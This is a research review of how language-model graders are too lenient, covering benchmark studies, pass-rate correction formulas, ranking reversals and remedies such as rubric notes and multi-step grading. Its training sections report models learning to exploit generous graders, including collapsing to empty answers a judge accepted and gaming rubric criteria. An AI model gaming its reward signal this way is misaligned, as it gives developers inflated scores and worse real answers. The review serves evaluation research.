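A grader that doesn't know the right answer may accept a wrong one because it would have made the same mistake. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) includes a question about how leasing telephones for two years from 1 April 2023 affects a business's accounts for 2023. The business pays $3,000 at the start and $9,000 at the end of each year.

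The total cost is $21,000, or $875 a month, so the expense for the nine months to December is $7,875. A judge that confused the expense with the money already paid would calculate $3,000. It would then pass a student who made the same mistake and fail one who gave the right answer.

Financial professionals wrote 160 questions of this kind with full solutions, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an existing test. Experts then decided whether 1,200 model answers were correct. Five models judged the same answers with and without an expert's solution. The table shows their agreement with the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance), with separate results for questions the judge had itself answered correctly and questions it had got wrong.

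| Judge | Had answered correctly: no solution | Had answered correctly: expert solution | Had answered wrongly: no solution | Had answered wrongly: expert solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

On questions the judges had answered incorrectly, their verdicts were not much better than chance until they saw a correct solution. Having a judge write its own solution first helped little. Krumdick and colleagues also gave the judges solutions that GPT-4o had written and experts had confirmed were correct, and agreement was nearly as high as with solutions the experts had written themselves.

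This shows that ignorance makes judges unreliable, but not that it makes them generous. Giving judges an expert solution reduced both the share of wrong answers they passed and the share of right answers they failed. Overlooking an error raises a mark and imagining one lowers it, so the average mark depends on which happens more often. A grader tends to overlook more errors than it imagines when most of the work is wrong but plausible. That may be why graders without help were so generous to weak proofs.

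These judges date from 2024, and newer models can answer many more questions of this kind. Ignorance should therefore matter less in ordinary coursework now, and more in work at the edge of what models can do. Ignorance also can't explain why a grader passes work after identifying the error, as Shen and colleagues' code reviewers often did.

### When models mark models

Some generosity might be specific to text written by models. In Krumdick and colleagues' study, judges passed wrong answers more often when they had written the answers themselves. The proof study gives more detail, because three of its graders had also written the proofs. These are their average differences from the experts' marks when they had both a solution and a marking scheme:

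| Grader | Proofs by o3 | Proofs by Gemini 2.5 Pro | Proofs by DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | −0.37 | +0.31 | −0.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.09 | +1.42 | +0.45 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +0.23 | +0.96 | +0.99 |

Gemini was far too generous to its own proofs, but the other two graders, DeepSeek-R1 and o3, were also more generous to Gemini's proofs than to o3's. DeepSeek-R1 was about as generous to Gemini's proofs as to its own, and o3 was harshest on its own proofs. Something in Gemini's proofs, perhaps the kind of mistake they contained, seems to have misled all three graders.

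A judge may favour its own answers because it prefers their style, or because it misses mistakes that it would make itself. Krumdick and colleagues' results fit the second explanation better. Judges wrongly passed their own answers more often than other answers, especially when they had no reference solution or used one they had written. An expert's solution reduced this gap, but a correct solution should have made less difference if style were the whole explanation.

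Limited evidence also suggests that language models favour feedback written by models. In *MAGIC* (2025), o4-mini compared essay comments written by a system of models with comments written by people. It favoured the models' comments, a result that human preferences did not support. But the comparison used 12 pairs of comments, which two of the paper's authors judged on five criteria.

Other results suggest that judges don't generally prefer model-written text. Favouritism toward models from the same company was small in QEDBench, and judges in two other studies preferred text labelled "human". Gemini 3 Pro also overmarked mathematics answers by high-school students, so graders can be generous to human work too.

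Models often mark student essays harshly but are generous toward proofs and patches by other models. This difference may reflect the kind of work rather than who wrote it, because a grader can pass a flawed proof by missing one false step, while an essay rarely has a single fatal error to miss. Higher marks for model-written essays would not prove that graders favor models either, because those essays might be better. A fair test would need human-written and model-written work of the same kind that experts had given equal marks.

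### What remains tangled

The evidence that graders miss errors is strongest for proofs and technical questions, because researchers changed the information given to the grader and its marks moved closer to the experts'. But the marking scheme's large effect suggests that graders often also misjudge how many marks to deduct for an error. For essays, the best evidence concerns style, though it explains unfairly low marks for rough writing better than generous marks.

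It is still hard to tell whether graders are generous because they reward fluent writing or because they miss errors, since fluent writing may hide a proof's mistake. Researchers could write a plain and a polished version of each flawed proof and have models grade both, with and without the experts' marking scheme. If the polished version scored higher only without the scheme, its style would probably be hiding the error. If it scored higher either way, the grader would be rewarding style even when it had what it needed to judge the mathematics.

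Training to please is a plausible but untested cause of generous marking. Researchers could test this fairly directly with the published stages of OLMo 3. They could have the model mark the same anonymous proofs before and after preference training, and check which of the problems it could solve at each stage. If it passed more flawed proofs afterwards, but was no worse at solving the problems and no more likely to pass sound proofs by chance, preference training would be the most likely cause.

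## What generous judging does to pass rates, rankings and training

People rarely read a grader's verdicts one at a time. Developers look at the share of answers that passed and compare it with another model's share. They may also use the verdicts to pick the best of several answers or to train the next model. When a generous grader passes wrong answers, it affects each of these uses differently, and some of them still work quite well.

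### Fourteen judges and 366 faulty programs

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) tested how well models judge feedback on beginners' code. They had 14 models each fix 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students and comment on particular lines. Each model then judged every comment, including its own, as valid or invalid. A comment was invalid if it gave wrong advice or described code that was not in the student's program. Human experts checked the comments from six of the models.

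Most of the judges passed more than 96% of valid comments but caught less than 25% of invalid ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid comments (53.5%) but passed the fewest valid ones (83.8%). The research group's summary, AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, describes a typical judge as "essentially rubber-stamping everything".

Overall agreement with the experts hid this, because only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid. Suppose a judge with rates of 96% and 25% marks 1,000 comments:

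| | Valid comments | Invalid comments |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passed | 888 | 56 |
| Judge failed | 37 | 19 |
| Total | 925 | 75 |

The judge agrees with the experts 90.7% of the time, which is less than the 92.5% it would score by passing everything. A developer who checked only its rejections would not see that it passes too much work, and might conclude that it was too strict, because two-thirds of those rejections are mistakes.

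### Why majority votes miss the same errors

Jain and colleagues tried a majority vote, which passed a comment only if at least eight of the 14 judges called it valid. They measured each method by its largest error, across the six models, in estimating the share of a model's comments that were valid. That error was 17.6 points for the worst single judge and 14.8 for the majority vote.

Part of this error came from missing or unusable verdicts, which made up about 9.7% of the total. Most were due to formatting problems, and a missing vote counted against the comment. Repairing most of these records cut the majority's worst error to 4.8 points, but the majority still caught only 19.2% of the invalid comments. More than a quarter of the invalid comments were missed by all 14 judges, so no way of counting votes could have caught them.

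Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much judges' errors overlap. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, then k judges carry as much information as this many independent ones:

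k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are worth 2.18 independent votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, whereas nine judges with independent errors would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9% of the items. People disagree about many of the sentences, so the accuracy figures are lower than they would be in most grading. But the panel was also worth about two votes when it compared chatbot answers.

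Jain and colleagues' alternative was a veto, which fails a comment if at least four of the 14 judges mark it invalid. This reduced the worst error to 2.8 points, and missing votes hardly affected it. The veto caught only 30.9% of the invalid comments while passing 95.5% of the valid ones. In a 1,000-comment batch like the one above, it would wrongly pass about 52 comments and wrongly fail about 42. These mistakes nearly cancel, so the pass rate comes out at 93.5% when the true figure is 92.5%. A developer could use the veto to estimate how good a model's feedback is, but it would be poor at deciding which comments students see. The researchers also needed the experts' labels to set the threshold at four, and another task might need a different number.

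### The observed pass rate

A simple formula gives the pass rate that a grader will report. Let p be the true share of correct work, a the grader's true positive rate and b its true negative rate. The grader passes a share a of the correct work, which adds ap to the pass rate. It also passes a share 1 − b of the wrong work, which adds (1 − b)(1 − p). The observed pass rate, q, is therefore:

q = ap + (1 − b)(1 − p)

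Rearranging the terms shows how q depends on the quality of the work:

q = (1 − b) + (a + b − 1)p

The first part, 1 − b, is what the pass rate would be if every answer were wrong. The multiplier a + b − 1, which statisticians call Youden's J, is the share of any real difference in quality that appears in the pass rate. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that passes right and wrong work equally often.

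The table applies the formula to the rates of a typical judge from *Beyond Consensus* and of Claude Opus 5.5 in Shen and colleagues' study of code review.

| True share correct | Pass rate if a = 0.96, b = 0.25 | Pass rate if a = 0.94, b = 0.53 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75.0% | 47.0% |
| 20% | 79.2% | 56.4% |
| 40% | 83.4% | 65.8% |
| 60% | 87.6% | 75.2% |
| 80% | 91.8% | 84.6% |
| 100% | 96.0% | 94.0% |

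With the first judge, a model that is right 60% of the time and one that is right 80% of the time appear to be 4.2 points apart instead of 20. With the second judge, the gap is 9.4 points. A developer would need about ten times as many answers to tell the 4.2-point gap from chance with the same confidence as the 20-point gap.

Generous judging raises the pass rate of the worst work the most. The first judge adds 75 points to the pass rate of a model that is always wrong, and slightly understates that of a model that is right more than 95% of the time. This is why the judges' pass rates in *Beyond Consensus* could look plausible. When 92.5% of comments are valid, a judge with these rates passes 94.4% of them all. If only half were valid, it would still pass 85.5%.

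Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found inflation of this size in practice. Two small models answered multiple-choice questions. A judge then read their reasoning, with the final answer removed, and decided whether it led to the correct answer. Gemma 3 12B answered 33.4% of the law questions correctly, but Mistral Large, as judge, passed 72.3% of its answers.

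### Working back to the true rate

Anyone who knows a and b can solve the formula for p:

p = (q + b − 1) / (a + b − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, from a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is when the screening test makes mistakes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to model judges and adds a confidence interval. For the observed pass rate of 87.6%, the estimator gives (0.876 + 0.25 − 1) / 0.21 = 0.126 / 0.21 = 60%, the true pass rate.

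When the judge is poor, small measurement errors change the corrected result a lot. If the developer had measured b as 0.20 instead of 0.25, the result would be 0.076 / 0.16, or 47.5%, which is 12.5 points lower. A five-point error in b is easy to make because b can only be measured on wrong answers. With 75 wrong answers, the standard error of b is about five points, and if only 7.5% of the work is wrong, people have to check about 1,000 answers to find 75. Dividing by 0.21 also makes random variation in the pass rate almost five times larger.

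In extreme cases the correction gives no usable answer. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that monitored agents carrying out transactions with customers. The judge flagged nothing in one batch, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The formula then gives a zero or negative share of defective work.

Jain and colleagues used the same equation in a way that depends less on any one measurement. They had 196 pass rates, one for each pairing of 14 judges with 14 authors, and used them to estimate 42 unknowns: the true quality of each author's comments and the two rates of each judge. With no human labels, the worst error was 15.8 points, because the estimates reproduced the judges' generosity. Adding the experts' labels for one author reduced the error to about that of the veto, and adding labels for five reduced it to 1.2 points.

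That last figure makes the method look somewhat better than it is. Calibration used five of the six labelled authors and left only one for testing, so the "worst" error was the error on a single author, averaged over the six possible choices. The veto's 2.8 points, by contrast, was the largest of six errors. The authors also had very similar rates of valid comments, between 92.8% and 95.4% for five of them. Ignoring the judges and guessing that each author matched the average of the other five would have given an average error of about 2.3 points. The regression did better than that, but a proper test would need authors that differed more.

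### When rankings survive

A generous judge can still rank authors correctly. If a and b are the same for every author and the judge is better than chance, a higher p always gives a higher q, although the gaps between authors shrink.

*Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) is one of the early reports of leniency in model judges. The judges checked nine models' answers to 400 trivia questions against reference answers. Some agreed with people on more than 90% of answers and still gave a model a total score more than ten points away from the human one. To measure leniency, the researchers assumed that a judge gets a certain share of verdicts right and guesses the rest. For seven of the eight judges reported, the estimated chance of guessing "correct" rather than "incorrect" ranged from 69% to 99%.

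The leniency was greatest when an answer left something out. GPT-4 Turbo rejected 98.3% of answers that named the wrong person or thing, but only 33.9% of those that gave just part of the required answer, such as listing "Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth" among the Tudor monarchs without their numbers. Llama 3 70B rejected 23.3% of these incomplete answers. Many teachers would accept that list too, so some of this leniency may be harmless.

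Mistral 7B, a small and lenient judge, agreed with people much less than the best judges did, but its ranking of the nine models had a correlation of 0.98 with the human ranking. The nine ranged from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4 Turbo, which made many of the gaps between them large. Models of similar ability are harder to rank. In Fiedler's mathematics test, two models were only 0.3 points apart, but both judges put the worse one ahead by about four points, and the confidence intervals excluded a tie.

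### When rankings reverse

The ranking can change when a judge treats some authors' errors more leniently than others', as judges often do. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's answers to questions with known solutions. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers by Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models tended to contradict themselves or make other visible mistakes, while strong models carried an early mistake through consistently, so their arguments looked sound even though the conclusions were false.

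This pattern favours models that are already ahead, so it would usually exaggerate their lead without changing the order. It also makes a judge more generous as the model it assesses improves, so a developer who measured b on last year's model would underestimate how many of the new model's errors the judge lets through. Generosity alone could reverse a ranking if the weaker of two models made the more convincing mistakes.

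Fiedler's biology questions provide a real reversal. The table shows the results with Mistral Large as the judge:

| | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| True share correct | 76.6% | 71.8% |
| Judge's true positive rate | 74.6% | 98.8% |
| Judge's true negative rate | 34.8% | 39.5% |
| Observed pass rate | 69.9% | 82.6% |

Gemma was really 4.8 points better than Qwen but appeared 12.7 points worse. The judge was generous to both models' wrong answers, but the ranking reversed mainly because it failed a quarter of Gemma's correct answers and almost none of Qwen's. Fiedler measured the judge's two rates on a separate third of the questions, so they don't reproduce the pass rates exactly.

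Correcting the scores with the judge's error rates on only one model made the comparison worse. Developers may be tempted to do this because human labels are expensive. When Fiedler applied Qwen's rates to both models, Gemma appeared to be 33 points behind, a confident but wrong result. Using separate rates for each model removed that error, but the confidence interval ran from Gemma being about 64 points behind to 53 ahead.

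A different method, PPI++, recovered the right order, but it put Gemma ahead by about 14 points, three times the true lead. In this method, people mark a sample of each model's answers, and the judge's verdicts on the remaining answers only adjust the average from that sample. If the judge is unreliable, the adjustment shrinks toward zero and the estimate relies mostly on the human marks.

On the law questions, Mistral Large inflated both models' scores by about 39 points. Because the inflation happened to be nearly equal, the gap between the models was 2.5 points under its grading, close to the true gap of 2.6. A developer who checked only the gap would have thought the judge was excellent.

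### Picking the best of many answers

Developers can often get better results by having a model write many answers and submitting one that a grader accepts. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, worked out how far a flawed grader limits this. Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability p, and the system picks at random among the answers the grader passes. If the grader passes none, the system submits nothing and fails. The chance of submitting a correct answer after N attempts is:

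(ap / q) × (1 − (1 − q)^N)

The first part is the share of passed answers that are correct, which doesn't change with more attempts. The second part is the chance that the grader passes at least one answer, which quickly approaches 1. With p = 0.6, a = 0.96 and b = 0.25, the limit is 0.576 / 0.876, or 65.8%, and three attempts already give 65.6%. Ten attempts would almost certainly include a correct answer, but this grader cannot reliably pick it out. If b rose to 0.75, the limit would be 85.2%.

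A grader that gives marks has a similar limit. When a system makes many attempts and submits the answer with the highest mark, its success depends on how often answers at the very top of the scale are correct. Giving full marks to flawed answers is therefore especially damaging here, even if the grader ranks weaker answers well.

Asking more judges helps only under certain conditions. Iyengar shows that a majority vote lowers the limit if it increases the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of correct ones. Suppose one judge accepts 80% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones, and a majority of several judges accepts 88% and 65%. The vote multiplies the acceptance rate by 1.1 for correct answers and by 1.3 for wrong ones. If half the answers are correct, the share of accepted answers that are correct falls from about 62% to 58%.

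Real judges met this condition on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, where a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight judges. They did not meet it on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, so a developer has to test the judges on the task they will grade.

Selection also helps weaker models more than stronger ones. When Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o to filter answers to fairly easy mathematics problems, the gap between Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 2 27B narrowed from 10.3 points to 2.5. The strongest models gained much less because GPT-4o rarely caught their errors.

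### When the grader supplies the reward

Many developers now train models on a grader's scores. The model writes several answers to each question, the grader scores them, and training makes the answers with above-average scores more likely. A grader that adds the same amount to every score does no harm here, because the average rises by the same amount.

Random mistakes also do surprisingly little harm. If a grader passes a share a of correct answers and fails a share b of wrong ones, a correct answer earns a + b − 1 more on average than a wrong one, which is Youden's J again. With a = 0.96 and b = 0.25, this advantage is about a fifth of what a perfect grader would give, but training still pushes the model toward correct answers.

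In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of errors in such rewards and found that random errors mostly slow learning. In one experiment, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and a Qwen model still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were correct. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports experiments with similar results. But other models tolerated much less noise, and slower learning can mean a worse final model when the training budget is limited.

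Wrongly passing work also seems to harm training more than wrongly failing it. In *Rate or Fate?* (2026), models learned to write code from rewards with the same J but different mixtures of errors. Gupta and Joshi report final scores of 20.8 when there were no errors, 16.0 when most errors were undeserved fails, and 14.6 when most were undeserved passes.

Real graders are rarely generous at random, and which bad answers they pass matters more than how often they pass them. If the grader always passes a certain kind of bad answer, and the model being trained sometimes writes such answers, training will make them more common. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which the grader wrongly passed any answer containing the word "python". The model's accuracy on arithmetic problems ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with correct rewards. In another study, where nobody had planted a weakness,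 five of ten training runs with a model judge collapsed, and the trained model mostly submitted empty answers that the judge accepted.

A grading mistake is less dangerous if the model being trained can't learn to trigger it. For example, training on a set of programming tests known to pass some incorrect code inflated the model's rewards but didn't change its accuracy on other problems.

### Training on a generous rubric grader

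*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) examines training with ordinary graders and no planted errors. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer medical and science questions. A grader checked each answer against a rubric written for that question, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria the grader marked as met. Some runs used a weak grader, GPT-4o mini, and others used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. The researchers checked both graders against a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which were not used in training.

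With the weak grader, rewards rose sharply while the panel's scores improved much less and then levelled off. Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the model had just begun to receive credit and counted how many of these all three panel members rejected:

| Grader used in training | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
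| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training, most of the new credit given by the weak grader, GPT-4o mini, was undeserved. A check before training would have given little warning, because GPT-4o mini was then wrongly crediting only about 10% of all the medical criteria and 20% of all the science criteria. These rates aren't directly comparable with the later result, which covers only newly credited criteria, but many developers would have found them tolerable.

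The panel was made up of models, so it could miss the same problems as the graders, but a separate medical test, HealthBench, showed the same decline. The model trained with the weak grader reached its best score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The one trained with the stronger grader was still improving at the end.

Mahmoud and colleagues also used GPT-5.4 to sort by type more than 53,000 wrongly credited criteria that training had rewarded. In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of a multi-part criterion. In 35%, the grader filled a gap in the answer's favour, either by inferring an unstated claim from context or by overlooking a missing reason or qualification. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related idea or the right general topic in place of the specific point. The proportions hardly changed during training and were similar for the two graders,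 although the weak one made about seven times as many errors.

Training with the stronger grader still produced answers that judges preferred only when they used the rubric. Judges without a rubric preferred the original model's answers. The trained model covered more of the rubric's points, but its answers were less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Here the grader mostly followed its instructions, but the rubric left out qualities that mattered.

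*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports both problems in medical consultations. On nearly half of the criteria written by physicians, a judge from the same family as the training grader passed the trained model's answers when DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed them, up from about a quarter before training. Without a rubric, DeepSeek preferred the untrained model in about two-thirds of comparisons, and GPT-5.6 Luna preferred it in nearly all. But both judges preferred the trained model in dialogue and writing.

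Developers can use a second judge to check whether a model is learning to exploit a generous grader during training. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a stronger judge from another company's model family re-marks the model's answers every 20 steps. If the training grader is just more generous, the gap between the two judges' scores stays about the same. If the gap grows, the model is probably learning to write answers that only the training grader accepts.

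## Ways to make a grader ask for evidence, and how they overshoot

People who use model graders have tried to make them less generous by rewriting their instructions, giving them more to compare the work with, and sending doubtful verdicts to a person. Each remedy suits a particular failure. Asking a grader to quote the work, for example, should stop it from giving credit for missing reasoning, but won't help if it has overlooked an error. Most of these remedies can also make a grader reject good work, so a lower average mark doesn't prove that a remedy has worked.

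### Quoting the answer

A grader that must quote the words behind each mark should be less likely to credit a step the student never wrote. For example, the answer "The speeds are the same because of energy" contains nothing the grader could quote to support a mark for "potential energy becomes kinetic energy".

In 2024, Chen and Wan found that GPT-4o agreed less with human graders when it had to quote evidence for its marks. The model marked 96 answers to a water-slide question with the same detailed rubric and two sets of instructions. One set asked it to compare the answer with each rubric item and then decide. The other made it fill in a template by quoting the rubric item, quoting the most relevant words in the answer (or stating that there were none), choosing whether the two were similar, very different or irrelevant to each other, and giving 1 or 0. With the template, the share of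 answers whose marks differed from both human graders' rose from 14.6% (14 answers) to 28.1% (27 answers). On two other questions, it rose by only one to three percentage points. The share includes marks that were too high as well as too low, so it doesn't show whether the template made GPT-4o harsher.

The template may have failed because it had the grader judge similarity. Chen and Wan suspect that models compare the wording of an answer with the wording of the rubric, while people try to follow the student's thinking. A physicist reads ½mv² = mgh as conservation of energy, though the equation shares no words with that phrase. A grader that can only choose between "similar" and "very different" cannot explain the connection.

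Even a good quotation rule has limits. When Fenollosa used Gemini to mark project reports, it invented quotations, which a simple text search would expose. Real quotations can also support the wrong conclusion. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes judges that over-reward code for conventional names, clean structure and helpful comments, and give too little weight to defects that appear only when the code runs. One judge gave 4 out of 5 to work that a human gave 2. A judge could quote the conventional names accurately and still miss such defects, so running the code would give better evidence.

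Developers can also train a grader to tie its marks to evidence. In *EDIT*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used signals from inside a model to find faulty steps in its written reasoning about a mark, such as those that drew little on the student's answer or the mark scheme. They rewrote only those steps, with help from a rubric checklist, and trained the model on the corrected reasoning. They then edited the rubric to test whether the marks changed accordingly, and the trained model responded more than any other system they evaluated. A second phase of training made it more accurate and preserved most of this responsiveness.

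### Notes in the rubric

Clarifying the rubric has worked better than requiring the grader to quote evidence. In another of Chen and Wan's questions, a spring launches a ball and students have to find its speed at a certain height. GPT-4o was too strict. It required students to mention the spring's final energy, even though that is zero, and it looked for particular symbols where some students had explained the same quantity in words. After Chen and Wan added notes on both cases to the rubric, the share of marks that differed from both human graders' fell from 21.7% to 9.6% (from 18 of the 83 answers to 8).

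These notes mainly corrected harshness, but notes can also rule out undeserved credit. For a question about two colliding boulders, GPT-4o's new notes allowed no credit for "momentum equation" alone or for "put them together" in place of Pythagoras' theorem. The share of disputed marks was 29.9% with the instructor's original notes and 18.2% with the new ones. A rubric with no notes gave 20.8%, so most of the improvement came from removing the original notes. Chen and Wan think the original notes had emphasised some ways of expressing an idea over other equally good ones.

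They also wrote the new notes after reading the same answers they later used to test them. Another class might make different mistakes, so the notes could help less there.

A single word in a rubric can make a grader too literal. *Towards Reliable LLM Grading Through Self-Consistency and Selective Human Review* (Korthals, Akrong and colleagues, 2026) revised a rubric from the same team's earlier study. The old rubric took off a point if a student did not "explicitly" mention division by zero, and GPT-4o often penalised students who wrote that you cannot divide by 0. The new one took off the point only if a student had not "somehow" explained or mentioned this, and the share of wrong marks for that question fell from 45% to 14%. The graders and the human reference marks had also changed, so the wording may not explain the whole improvement.

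*Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (2026), a review, also concludes that a task-specific rubric improves agreement between automatic and human graders more than anything else.

Marked examples can help strong graders recognise bad work. In *ChartJudgeBench* (2026), models judged charts that other models had edited. Four examples raised Gemini 3 Pro's true negative rate from 64.0% to 84.3% and GPT-5.2's from 69.6% to 82.5%. Two weaker judges gained about four points each, and a third, LLaVA-Critic-R1, gained nothing. This rate covers only the flawed charts, so it would also rise if a judge had simply become harsher.

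### Strict and liberal instructions

The simplest remedy is to tell the grader how strict to be. This makes it stricter or more lenient overall, so whether it helps depends on how strict the grader was before.

*LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* tested six model configurations on 28 students' answers to seven questions from a university exam in discrete mathematics. The baseline instructions required explicit evidence and complete justification. These proved too harsh, so the researchers wrote liberal instructions that gave credit for valid ideas despite imperfect notation or presentation.

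The table shows results for five of the configurations. The error is the average difference, in points, between the model's total and the human total. A correlation of 1 would mean the model's totals rose and fell exactly in line with the human ones.

| Model | Error, baseline | Error, liberal | Correlation, baseline | Correlation, liberal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12.66 | 8.00 | 0.58 | 0.34 |
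| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 12.46 | 8.16 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 14.70 | 11.79 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Thinking | 15.96 | 11.25 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16.29 | 11.14 | 0.48 | 0.46 |

The error of the sixth model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also fell, from 18.39 to 13.75. Liberal instructions brought every model closer to the human marks but did not consistently make the models better at telling strong students from weak ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro seems to have become worse at it, though with 28 students a drop from 0.58 to 0.34 could be chance. The errors were also still large. The human totals spanned only about 30 points, and even the best result was off by more than a quarter of that on average.

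According to the paper, a liberal grader may give credit for reasoning it has inferred, so it should award credit only when it can identify a fragment of the student's answer that supports the rubric item. Clumsy wording can still earn the mark under this rule. The experiment did not test the rule separately, and Chen and Wan's template shows that a similar idea can go wrong in practice.

In *LLM-as-a-Judge*, Overton, of the University of Idaho, recommends the opposite adjustment. Overton had GPT-OSS-120B score explanations that four models wrote while classifying the sentiment of texts. It rated them on nine qualities, and many of the averages were close to the maximum of 5, even though its instructions already included being "very critical". Overton then added three lines telling it to be a harsh but fair evaluator. The scores fell and became more spread out, which Overton took as a sign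 that the judge was now detecting differences it had missed.

Overton had no human marks, so it's unclear whether the harsher scores were more accurate. The extra spread also did little to separate the models. The gap between the best model at the sentiment task and a weak one included for comparison, averaged over the nine qualities, grew from about 0.02 points to 0.04. The largest change was to the explanations by GPT-OSS itself. Their average coherence score fell from 4.86 to 3.63, while the other three models' scores fell by between 0.39 and 0.53. Overton calls this a possible overreaction. GPT-OSS was one of the better models at the task, but its explanations scored lowest for coherence under the harsh instructions.

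A larger test found a similar pattern. *Beyond Consensus: Downward Bias and Role Asymmetry in Multi-Agent LLM Judges* (2026), which shares only its main title with Jain and colleagues' paper, gave six judges a strict role. Their average scores fell by 0.754 points for Korean essays and 0.613 for summaries. A lenient role changed the averages by less than 0.1 in either task. It seems much easier to make these judges harsher than more generous, and neither role clearly improved how they ranked the work.

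Telling a small judge to be strict or lenient can lower its accuracy. In *SLMJury* (2026), a strict role lowered Phi-4-mini's accuracy by 11.9 points when it could write a long assessment, because it began reversing verdicts that had been right. The drop nearly vanished when it had room for only a few words and couldn't reconsider. A lenient role lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by 10.2 points. The role's instructions mentioned partial credit and minor errors, and the model started to pass wrong solutions whose reasoning looked plausible. The best judges' accuracy barely changed under any role.

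Longer instructions also made judges stricter in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's tests, but raising the models' reasoning effort affected neither accuracy nor leniency.

Judges may also turn against good work more easily than they come to accept bad work. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), judges that inspect the work of agents were right about a task and then read a claim that the agent had done badly or well. The table shows how often a false claim made them change to the wrong verdict:

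| Tasks | Failed sound work after "did badly" | Passed flawed work after "did well" |
|---|---|---|
| Database | 61% | 34% |
| File system | 50% | 18% |
| Deep search | 53% | 14% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 28% | 5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 21% | 36% |

A grader told to be harsh may take that as a hint that the work is bad, even though nobody has said so. In *The Memory Trap*, notes with requests for strict feedback led models to claim there were flaws in many sound arguments. Developers who make a grader stricter therefore need to check how it now grades good work.

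### Grading in several steps

Grading olympiad proofs shows why correcting a generous standard takes more than a harsher prompt. In *RefGrader*, Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade model-written proofs from 0 to 7. When it listed a proof's errors and gave a mark in a single pass, it almost never gave less than 3, even to proofs that deserved 0. On proofs from two 2025 olympiads, its marks were off by 2.32 points on average, while giving every proof the average human mark would have been off by about 1.87. Gemini could distinguish complete proofs from incomplete ones but couldn't judge how much progress the incomplete ones had made.

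The researchers then split the grading into five steps:

1. Gemini sorts correct solutions from an online forum into groups that use similar approaches.
2. It finds the group closest to the proof it has to grade.
3. It breaks the reference solution into its main ideas and smaller steps.
4. It divides the seven points among them, which produces a rubric for this problem and approach.
5. It looks for errors in the proof, including contradictions with the reference solution, and marks the proof with the rubric.

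They also tried two ways of dividing the points. One gave more points to ideas that are harder to think of, and the other gave points for reaching particular intermediate results. The table shows the average error for the 2025 proofs and for 90 solutions to problems from earlier International Mathematical Olympiad shortlists.

| Method | 2025 olympiads | Shortlist problems |
|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 2.32 | 1.76 |
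| Single pass with a matching reference solution | 2.27 | 1.58 |
| Five steps | 1.49 | 1.26 |
| Five steps, more points for harder ideas | 1.33 | 1.19 |
| Five steps, points for intermediate results | 1.26 | 1.20 |

On the 2025 proofs, the reference solution alone made almost no difference. Most of the improvement came from turning it into a rubric that specified how much credit Gemini should give an unfinished proof. Only the second and fifth of the method's five steps have to be repeated for each new proof, because a developer can sort the solutions and write the rubrics once per problem.

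Adding steps to the grading process does not by itself make grading more accurate. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, compared five ways for models to use a rubric when grading school essays, biology answers, agents' attempts to order DNA and chatbots' replies to harmful requests. Putting the whole rubric in one plain request usually worked best. When GPT-4.1 graded the chatbots' replies this way, its average error was 9.8% of the scale. Splitting the rubric into weighted sub-criteria raised the error to 23.5%, and having a model rewrite the rubric raised it to 43.6%.

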